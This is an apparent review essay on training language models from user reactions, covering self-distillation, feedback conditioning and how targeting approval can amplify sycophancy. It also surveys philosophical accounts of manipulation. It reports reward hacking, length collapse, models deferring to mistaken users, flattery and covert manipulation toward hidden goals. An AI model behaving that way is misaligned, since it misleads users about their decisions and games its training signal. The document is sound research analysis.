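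During training, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers higher than those of the feedback-conditional policy, although the two models were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. That is plausible, but some of the difference in scores might reflect clearer working, which accuracy doesn't measure.

The experiments so far used comments in the style of a professional reviewer. Luo and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano write as an ordinary user, with colloquial remarks about being pleased or confused. In a comparison that used smaller batches of problems, average accuracy was 35.3 per cent with the reviewer-style comments and 32.8 per cent with the user-style ones. The lower figure was still 5.8 points above the base model, so vague personal reactions can evidently improve a model's mathematics.

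However, these simulated users knew more than most real ones, because the prompt that produced their comments also contained the correct final answer. In one sample comment, the simulated user even says that the result matches the number they were expecting. Someone who asks for help with a problem usually doesn't have a number in mind, and could be just as satisfied with a confident mistake. The loss with real users would probably be larger than 2.5 points.

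When the pool of favourable comments included praise for concision, the online loop also produced shorter answers over successive rounds, and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest that short answers earned approving comments, and training on those pairs made the next answers shorter still, until length collapsed. Removing the comments about length solved the problem, and answers then grew steadily longer. Concision is a reasonable goal, but training still took it too far. A pool of comments thanking the model for being supportive could set off a similar spiral toward flattery, if the commenter reliably rewarded it.

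### Learning from the user's next message

Users often reveal what was wrong with an answer without being asked to rate it. They report that code crashed, repeat an instruction or ask for a different tone. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on these replies through self-distillation, in which a model learns to respond without a piece of information as it would if it had that information.

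The model first answers the user as usual. Once the user has replied, the program adds the reply to the original prompt, just after the question. It introduces the reply with the words "The following is a future user message" and tells the model to use it as a guide. The program does not ask for a new answer. Instead it measures how likely the model, now informed of the reply, would have been to write each token of the answer it gave. It compares this with the token's probability without the reply:

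Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) ÷ π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the question, o is the user's reply, yᵢ is the token in position i of the answer, and y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The result is positive if knowing the reply makes the token more likely and negative if less likely. Training raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." For the informed model, which sees this complaint, YES is still a good start, but the rest of the sentence is a mistake. To use invented numbers, suppose the complaint raises the probability of YES from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of continuing past it from 0.5 to 0.05. The log-ratios are about +0.12 and −2.3, so training barely changes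 the probability of YES and strongly discourages the extra words. The next time someone asks for a YES or NO, the model is more likely to stop after one word, even though the prompt contains no complaint.

The method can identify which parts of an answer a reply is about. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" had the most negative values. When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the values were close to zero throughout, so the model would learn almost nothing from that reply.

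Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations between real people and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, containing about 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from WildFeedback, which favours exchanges where users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections. The researchers also trained one of the models on a random sample of the same size from the full logs. The table gives the results for the two Qwen3 models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

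| Benchmark | 4 billion, before → after | 8 billion, before → after | 8 billion, after training on the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 14.0 |
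| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on all five measures. The smaller one gained 8 points on general requests but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The other two models, both from the Olmo3 family, mostly made small gains. Language models judged AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so the biggest improvement in the table measures how often another model preferred the answers. This is useful evidence, but these judges may share some of people's bias toward pleasing answers.

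When the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate the logged answers directly, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying those answers. Many of the answers came from older models, and the users had often been unhappy with them. The users' replies therefore made poor answers useful for training.

The same method can adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style. In another experiment, a simulated user disliked filler praise such as "Good question", and the model learned to leave it out. So learning from reactions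 can reduce at least superficial flattery when the user finds it annoying.

### Replies from users who are wrong

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward misleading or evasive answers, and that their method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. They suggest that developers could tell the model how to interpret a reply by adding principles to the prompt that contains it.

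Their experiments provide little evidence on whether training on what users say makes a model more sycophantic. The judge in the personalisation tests was told to compare style, not factual correctness. The only test related to honesty was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses true statements over popular misconceptions. The larger Qwen3 model scored 0.366 before training and 0.365 after, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. This is mildly reassuring, but the test includes no user who holds a mistaken view or hopes for a particular answer. Luo and colleagues tested mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following, but not honesty.

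Suppose a model warns a café owner that sales will not cover the rent, and the owner mistakenly replies, "No, my cousin checked the figures and they're fine." If the informed model, which has seen this reply, defers to the owner, it will assign a lower probability to the warning. Training would then make the model less likely to warn the next owner, even though that owner has not objected.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect such deference. Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families, from the base model through each available stage of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in its prompt. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. When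 the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Self-distillation places the user's objection in the prompt and relies on the model's response to it, so both tendencies could distort what the model learns. This is an inference from their results, since they did not study self-distillation.

A model that changes its answer after an objection may be giving in to the user or correcting a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the balance between the two depends on how much the model can write in response. When it has no space to finish its reasoning, both look like one general tendency to change answers, and suppressing one suppresses the other. With enough space, the two become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

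Self-distillation from logged conversations is closer to the first situation, because the informed model evaluates an existing answer without a chance to reason first about whether the user is right. But real users probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, which makes deference less harmful. As an invented example, suppose 80 out of 100 disputed answers were right and the model abandoned a tenth of them, losing 8. It would have to correct 8 of the 20 wrong answers, or 40 per cent, to break even. If only 30 of the disputed answers were right, it would lose 3 and would need to correct only 3 of the 70 wrong ones. The same tendency to defer could therefore help with one set of conversations and do harm with another.

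Friendly replies can also mislead this kind of training for a more technical reason. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, varied what the informed model was shown while it evaluated solutions to mathematics problems. Comments that followed the solution step by step worked best, averaging 35.8 per cent accuracy, against 30.6 per cent for a complete reference solution and 19.7 per cent for GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and these are each method's best results at any point in training.

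The step-by-step comments had to repeat the correct steps word for word. When a comment only marked a step as correct, the informed model tended to assign lower probabilities to that step's tokens, so training would discourage the step. Kara and Ersoy suggest that models partly rely on copying text from the prompt, and a bare approval doesn't include the step's text for them to copy. A user who replies "great, that's right" might therefore reinforce a good answer less than expected, while a specific complaint gives the model something definite to change.

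Mistaken users pose a similar problem for a feedback-conditional policy. In their survey of the field, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) caution that models trained to condition on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including wrong ones.

### Wished-for and observed reactions

According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced the technique that Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted, a feedback-conditional policy uses feedback as a goal, while self-distillation uses it as information about whether an answer did what was asked.

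When the reply "Thanks, you've convinced me to sign the lease" is set as a goal, it directs the model to write whatever would lead the café owner to sign. If the model instead sees the reply as an observation, it has evidence about an answer it has already given. A capable model could compare the reply with the figures in the question and conclude that the owner had misunderstood something. A model pursuing the reply as a goal can't act on that conclusion, because an answer that prevented the misunderstanding would not have led to the reply. But observation loses this advantage if the informed model takes every happy reply as proof of a good answer.

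A model can also use a reaction that it predicts. Zeng and colleagues built a system that revises a draft until the predicted reply sounds satisfied. It learns to predict replies from those of a simulated user. After each training conversation, the program also generates the simulated user's replies to the drafts that the model discarded. This training improved the predictions, but they remained rough. On a 100-point measure of shared words, predicted and actual replies scored 44 in coding and 20 in mathematics. The training still improved the system's answers. Without it, its answers scored about 2 points lower in mathematics.

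The researchers used a fixed list of phrases to classify predicted replies as satisfied or not. For mathematics, they derived the phrases from 35,159 simulated replies labelled by whether the answer was correct, so classifying a reply as satisfied was close to judging the answer correct.

### Verdicts, feelings and scores

Conditioning a model on the user saying an answer is "correct and clear" can have the opposite effect to conditioning on the user saying "I'm satisfied." Another person can check whether an answer is correct and clear, but a user can sincerely say they're satisfied with an answer that is wrong.

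In the café example, 80 of the 100 possible answers are candid and 20 are flattering. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an accountant would say "the rent calculation is right" after 60 per cent of the candid answers and none of the flattering ones, which leave the calculation out. Conditioning on that comment removes all the flattering answers. Now suppose the owner would say "I feel so encouraged" after 10 per cent of the candid answers and 70 per cent of the flattering ones. Conditioning on this comment leaves 8 candid answers and 14 flattering ones, so the flattering share rises from 20 per cent to about 64 per cent. The result would be different for an owner who found a clear warning encouraging, but the comment would still describe the owner's mood rather than the plan.

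The wording of a comment doesn't show whether it judges the answer or expresses how the answer made the user feel. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Their ratings looked like verdicts but partly reflected how the replies made them feel. A verdict is a safer target when the person giving it can check the answer independently. In the mathematics experiments, GPT-5-nano could do this by comparing each result with the correct answer.

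Comments from people differ from the scores in games for a related reason. A player of Breakout earns points by hitting bricks, and no move can persuade the game to award more points for a brick. A person's reaction depends partly on what the answer has led them to believe. For a café owner who either believes that the plan is sound or doubts it, the chance of thanks is

P(thanks | answer) = P(believes | answer) × P(thanks | believes, answer) + P(doubts | answer) × P(thanks | doubts, answer)

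Suppose the owner gives thanks 90 per cent of the time when they believe in the plan and 30 per cent of the time when they doubt it, whichever answer they received. If they have a 10 per cent chance of believing in the plan after a candid answer, the chance of thanks is 36 per cent. If they have an 80 per cent chance of believing in it after a flattering answer, the chance of thanks is 78 per cent. Conditioning on thanks would then favour the flattering answer by more than two to one, although the plan is equally bad in both cases. This happens because the answer changes the beliefs of the person judging it, which no move in Breakout can do.

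The commenter in the experiments by Luo and colleagues falls somewhere between a game and a person in how easily it can be persuaded. It checked the final result against the correct answer, which confident writing could not change. But it was instructed to assess rigour, completeness and clarity without consulting that answer, so a persuasive solution could still have influenced it on those points.

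## Telling persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy apart

A model can change a café owner's mind by helping them see that sales won't cover the rent, or by convincing them that their plan is brilliant. Influence alone can't be what is wrong with manipulation or sycophancy, because advice that never influenced anyone's beliefs would be useless. The fault must lie in how the influence works or what it is for, and philosophers disagree about which.

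*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. One kind, rational persuasion, offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them. Another, manipulation, deliberately gets around or weakens the person's ability to reason. The paper treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Honest help is giving someone true and relevant information, in a form they can use, for a decision that remains theirs.

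In each of these examples, the café's forecast sales are too low to cover the rent.

| Kind of influence | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Honest help | The owner asks whether the plan is sound. The model shows the shortfall and how to check it. |
| Rational persuasion | The model argues openly against signing the lease and gives the calculation as its reason. |
| Manipulation without a false statement | The model dwells on three nearby cafés that went bankrupt, to frighten the owner out of signing, although it has evidence that they failed for unrelated reasons. |
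| Deception | The model tells the owner, falsely, that another tenant has already taken the premises. |
| Sycophancy | The owner mentions being proud of the plan. The model calls it excellent and leaves out the rent. |

The frightening stories and the lie about the other tenant would both keep the owner out of a bad lease, so influence can have a good result and still be dishonest. Real cases are often less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

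AI researchers often define *sycophancy* as giving answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, a definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses subtler cases, and they set three conditions: the user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer must shift towards that cue; and the shift must make the answer less sound, for example by leaving out a correction or accepting a doubtful premise. Warmth, sympathy and agreement don't count by themselves. Because an omission can make an answer less sound, a sycophantic answer need not contain a mistake. "People will love the concept" could be true of the café but sycophantic if it replaces a warning about the rent.

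Sycophancy overlaps with deception, but a model can agree with a user's false claim because it has made the same mistake. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) excludes such cases by testing only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. Motive is harder to deal with. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which draws on research into flattery between people, defines sycophancy as praise or support that serves the speaker's own interest, but it is not obvious what that interest would be for a language model.

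### Accounts of manipulation

Some philosophers think of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Joseph Raz, for instance, wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) illustrates this with the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden "Drink Coke" message gets the viewer to drink Coke without any deliberation.

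A guilt trip is a counterexample to defining manipulation as influence that bypasses deliberation. Its target may think hard about what they owe the other person, yet most people would call it manipulation. Widening the definition to include all non-rational influence would cover too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview makes a good impression without giving much evidence of what they are usually like, and that hardly seems manipulative.

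Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes a manipulator as adjusting another person's "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to the decision. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator thinks is ideal. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning lay-offs, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. He says nothing false, but he makes an irrelevant fact seem important.

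The same technique can be innocent if the speaker intends to move the listener towards the response the speaker sincerely thinks is right. For example, someone might describe a famine vividly so that a listener gives it the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a possible counterexample. A politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because such arguments win votes. The voters end up with reasonable beliefs, held for good reasons, so no lever has moved away from its ideal. Klenk thinks the politician still manipulates them.

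Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, reject Noggle's account using two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends openly parade fine martinis to create a desire that the person would be better off without. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation. In the second, friends secretly try to keep the person sober by posting articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues agree that this is the better choice, but they call it manipulation because the person doesn't know about the friends' plan.

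One definition of manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. It typically exploits a weakness in how people make decisions, such as a cognitive bias or a moment of insecurity, and it is more worrying when it targets one person's particular weaknesses. But the definition strictly requires only that someone has hidden the influence intentionally.

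The obvious counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the parent can see both the nagging and its purpose. Susser and colleagues reply to similar cases that if the target can't resist, this is coercion, and if they can, they have simply acted on bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it excludes many everyday examples of manipulation.

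It is also unclear what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the influence was produced. If it is how the influence was produced, any undisclosed AI-written text that influences someone would be manipulative. Susser and colleagues suggest the more practical test of whether the influence defeats assumptions people can normally rely on. By this test, graphic warnings on cigarette packets are not manipulative, because smokers can guess who put them there and why. They would be if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid for them to move people from smoking to drinking.

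The same test applies to reaction-conditioned generation. A café owner normally assumes that an assistant is trying to get the answer right. That assumption may be wrong if a developer has secretly told the assistant that the owner will accept the answer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. A secret target reaction is a hidden objective even when the answer is candid. If users were told that the developer tunes the assistant for approval, they could discount its praise.

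On Klenk's own account, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, and doesn't care whether it shows the other person reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. Klenk originally called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan in detail. The account covers nagging, guilt trips and insincere politicians, but it may be too broad. Klenk accepts that lovers and bantering friends manipulate each other, often harmlessly, and a job candidate who dresses well for an interview seems to qualify too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen concludes that no strict definition of manipulation is possible, and that influences resemble clear cases of it to varying degrees.

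### Four criteria for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is concerned with systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to. It identifies four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a diagram of causes and effects, and check whether any path from the system's action to its reward passes through a person's state of mind. A model trained to earn the café owner's thanks has such a path:

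answer → owner's belief in the plan → thanks → reward

The path shows that influencing the owner's belief could increase the model's reward, but the model may not have learned to do it. Even without that incentive, a model can pick up manipulative language by imitating novels and web pages.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This criterion separates a systematic pattern from an accident, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent.

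*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if they don't. This view has the same difficulty with nagging as the hidden-influence account. Covertness is also hard to test, because asking people whether a system tried to influence them may prompt them to say yes.

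Deciding whether influence caused *harm* requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. People also change their minds without AI, so their original opinions are a poor baseline. Someone also has to judge which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, a program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn would be manipulating them, even though it is meant to change what they believe.

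Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. A flattering answer that the café owner ignores may still do process harm, because it is an attempt to get around the owner's judgement. Outcome harm occurs only if the answer sways the owner and leaves them worse off. The distinction matters in practice because the researchers found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed people's minds. It also matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

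### Whether a conditioned model intends a reaction

One can argue that a model conditioned on acceptance doesn't intend its answers to be accepted. A perfectly conditioned model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference model's accepted answers, and the reference model generated those without any target.

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that supports this view. Roughly, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none was better by the system's own standards. In the original café example, the owner accepts flattering answers more readily, so a system that aimed for acceptance would always flatter. The conditioned model flatters only 31 per cent of the time, so it usually gives the kind of answer the owner is less likely to accept.

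A definition by Kenton and colleagues, also in Carroll's review, supports the opposite conclusion. They describe an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. When the owner has an accountant at the table, conditioning on the same target reduces flattery to 11 per cent. The model's behaviour changes with what the audience will accept, which is much of what people mean by aiming at something. The model would have to learn about the new audience first, as a human adviser would.

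Two models can behave identically and still be classified differently under the incentive criterion. Korbak and Perez noted that reward training with a KL penalty can target the same distribution as conditioning. But a model trained to win acceptance has an incentive to win it, because accepted answers receive more reward. A feedback-conditional policy in its offline stage has no such incentive, because it is trained only to reproduce the answer that drew a given comment, whether kind or harsh.

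The case for intent is stronger for some other systems. Best-of-N selection keeps the answer with the highest predicted score, so it chooses whichever answer best serves the target. A model that reasons in writing before it answers might note that the rent would upset the owner and omit it for that reason, which would fit Carroll's definition of intent directly.

Even if a conditioned model has no intent, its users may face something very like manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a digital platform and keeps whichever ones increase sales or votes. The resulting platform could have features that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, or call this influence only "manipulation-like". One could also hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care. In the café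 example, the developer who added the line about acceptance did want that reaction.

Klenk's account applies most directly to conditioning, which gives the same boost to a calculation and a compliment if they are equally likely to please. Any preference for giving reasons has to come from the reference model. But the account also seems to condemn a candid answer that the model gives only because an accountant will check it, even though the owner still gets honest help. An answer's content is therefore a better guide to whether it helped this owner, but to predict what a system will write for an owner who can't check, it is more useful to know on what basis the system selects answers.

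### Hard cases

A doctor gently tells a patient that a lump is cancer and adds, truthfully, that treatment usually works. If the patient leaves knowing the diagnosis and the choices, Noggle would class the doctor's gentleness as counselling, because she is trying to keep the patient's fear in proportion. She isn't hiding the gentleness either, since patients expect doctors to break bad news kindly. But if she expects her tone to make the patient think treatment can wait, she is in effect misstating the diagnosis.

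It is more questionable for a doctor to choose her words to get consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. The encyclopedia rejects some people's defence of such framing, that a surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, it argues, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. The same reply applies to a language model, which has to put something first in every answer. Giving both figures would at least let the patient see that the framing is a choice.

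A teacher who predicts which explanation a pupil will follow is also predicting a reaction, but the aim is for the pupil to understand, and a pupil who learned of the prediction would have no reason to object. A teacher who only wanted the pupil to nod might choose an explanation that sounds familiar, and the pupil might nod without understanding it. Even a teacher with a good aim can say something false when simplifying. A teacher who says that negative numbers have no square roots, knowing that mathematicians give them some, and wants the pupil to believe it is lying by Noggle's definition. The teacher could make the statement true by adding "among the numbers you know so far".

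An advocate in court may present only the facts that favour her client. This misleads nobody about what she is doing, because everyone knows her role and her opponent will present the other side. The same selection from an apparently neutral adviser can be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real recent crashes to keep them off a plane.

In one condition of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues created a similar situation by giving a model a covert goal and telling it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Even if the model stated only facts, the participant would not know it was acting as an advocate, so on the hidden-influence account it could still be manipulating them. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to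 each other. One reason to agree is that an advocate's role in court is public, whereas a chatbot's user may have no way to find out what the developer has asked it to achieve.

Finally, suppose that the café plan is excellent and the model praises it. Under the three conditions that Li and colleagues set, accurate praise based on the plan's merits is not sycophantic. But the model might have praised a bad plan in the same words. Noggle points out that someone who asserts what they believe to be false is lying even if the claim turns out to be true. A model that praises everything may have no belief about the plan, but its praise, like a liar's, doesn't help the user judge whether the plan is good.

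Suppose an owner thinks the plan has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If the model praises every sound plan and one in ten bad ones, its praise should raise the owner's estimate to 91 per cent. If it praises every plan, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. The owner can't tell from the praise alone which kind of model wrote it. To find out, someone would have to give the model a bad plan from an equally hopeful owner and see whether the answer changed.

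## When acceptance favours a pleasing falsehood

Developers who select a model's answers for acceptance may end up selecting praise for bad plans. The argument that they will has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system targets acceptance.
2. Users accept some false or flattering answers more often than they accept the model's answers on average.
3. The model sometimes writes answers of this kind.
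4. Therefore, conditioning on acceptance makes such answers more common.

Developers decide whether the first premise is true, although the mathematics experiment by Luo and colleagues showed that a model may ignore a target stated in its prompt. The third premise is easy to confirm. Most of the disagreement is about the second, which depends on the audience.

### The lift rule

Let M be the bad kind of answer. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by P(M) gives an exact rule for how much conditioning changes its share:

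P(M | accept) ÷ P(M) = P(accept | M) ÷ P(accept)

The left side is the lift, which is how many times more common the bad kind becomes after conditioning. The right side is the bad kind's acceptance rate divided by the acceptance rate of all answers. The lift is above 1 exactly when users accept the bad kind more often than average, which is the second premise. The third premise matters because the lift multiplies the bad kind's original share, so a share of zero would stay zero.

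Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's answers about the café are candid, 10 per cent are flattering and 30 per cent are vague. One owner has no way to check the forecast. Another has the previous tenant's accounts and compares every answer with them. The figures are invented:

| Kind of answer | Share before | First owner accepts | Share after | Second owner accepts | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
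| Candid | 60% | 50% | 58.8% | 90% | 80.6% |
| Flattering | 10% | 90% | 17.6% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Vague | 30% | 40% | 23.5% | 40% | 17.9% |

The first owner accepts 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.51 of all answers, so the lift for flattery is 0.9 ÷ 0.51, or about 1.8. The second owner accepts 0.67 of all answers, so the lift is 0.1 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.15. The model and the method are the same in both cases, so whether flattery becomes more or less common depends on what the audience can detect and what it likes. The accounts would make no difference to an owner who saw the shortfall in them and still preferred encouragement.

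Conditioning on acceptance increases the share of flattering answers whenever they are accepted more often than the average answer, even if candid answers are accepted more often still. Suppose the first owner accepted 48 per cent of flattering answers and 50 per cent of candid ones. The average acceptance rate would be only 46.8 per cent, because vague answers are accepted less often. Flattery would therefore grow from 10 to 10.3 per cent of answers, and candid answers from 60 to 64 per cent.

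The rule also limits how much a single round of conditioning can change the model's answers. No acceptance rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the lift can never exceed 1 ÷ P(accept). If users accept 90 per cent of answers, no kind of answer can become more than about 1.11 times as common. But if only 1 per cent of answers get a "love" emoji, conditioning on that emoji could make some kinds of answer up to 100 times as common. Targeting delight is therefore riskier than targeting mere acceptance. Repeating the conditioning on the resulting model would compound the lift in either case.

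Real audiences are mixed. Suppose that some owners can check and others can't, and that the model can't tell which it is talking to. Flattery then becomes rarer as long as more than about 41 per cent of owners can check, so the owners who can check protect the rest. This protection ends if the model can tell them apart. It would then flatter owners who can't check 17.6 per cent of the time, and those who can 1.5 per cent of the time.

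### Flattery in ordinary output

Current models produce plenty of flattery for conditioning to act on. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average. When given statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as lying about when one had sent some documents, the models endorsed the action in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position.

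Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that have since been replaced. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the more recent GPT-5.4-mini on 1,591 conflicts, each written from both sides. In 25 per cent of the conflicts, the model told both parties that they were not in the wrong when it had no special instructions. This may overstate the flattery somewhat, since both parties can be blameless. Telling the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement lowered the figure only to 19 per cent.

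### How people rate agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues about the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. So if two answers are equally truthful, the one that agrees with the user has an advantage. The second premise requires more than this, because people may care enough about truth to reject an answer that agrees with a mistake.

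Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the agreeable answer is arguably mistaken. Their 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The community had judged the poster in the wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were at fault. The second experiment, with 801 people, used the same dilemmas and told participants that the reply came from either an AI system or a person. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions either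 as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The supportive version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial systems did.

In the three experiments, people who received the supportive replies rated themselves as more in the right than those who received criticism, by 62, 43 and 25 per cent. They were also 28, 21 and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants who read a dilemma also wrote a message to the other person in it. Half of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism.

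People nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also reported more trust in the supportive system and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. A friendlier, more casual tone did not significantly change the quality ratings or how much the replies swayed people, so the difference came more from the content of the replies than from their tone.

These results support the second premise, but less strongly than they appear to. They compare flattery with criticism of the user, whereas the lift rule compares it with a model's average answer. In the live experiment, the critical chatbot had instructions to disapprove regardless of what the person had done. Participants who had behaved well would be right to give it a low rating, and nobody independently checked which ones had. The Reddit dilemmas avoid this problem to the extent that the forum's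 verdicts can be trusted. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say this was because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

The differences in ratings were also modest. A quality rating is not an acceptance rate, but suppose people accepted supportive answers 9 per cent more often than critical ones. If a model wrote equal numbers of each, conditioning on acceptance would raise the supportive share from 50 to 52 per cent. A 15 per cent difference would raise it to 53 per cent.

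### Neutral and ordinary models as comparisons

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, added the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot. They built this chatbot by having a second model call remove validating language from ordinary replies. In one study, 500 people each described a personal situation and talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming one.

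If a model used the three styles equally often, each would have a one-third share. By the lift rule, conditioning on being chosen would raise the affirming style's share to 54.6 per cent, a lift of 1.6. This lift is larger than the quality ratings suggested, perhaps because a forced choice counts even a slight preference as a win.

People who chose the affirming chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call it objective. A developer would therefore get different answers by asking people which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to and which gave the most objective advice. The study doesn't show that people preferred falsehoods, because some of them may have deserved the support.

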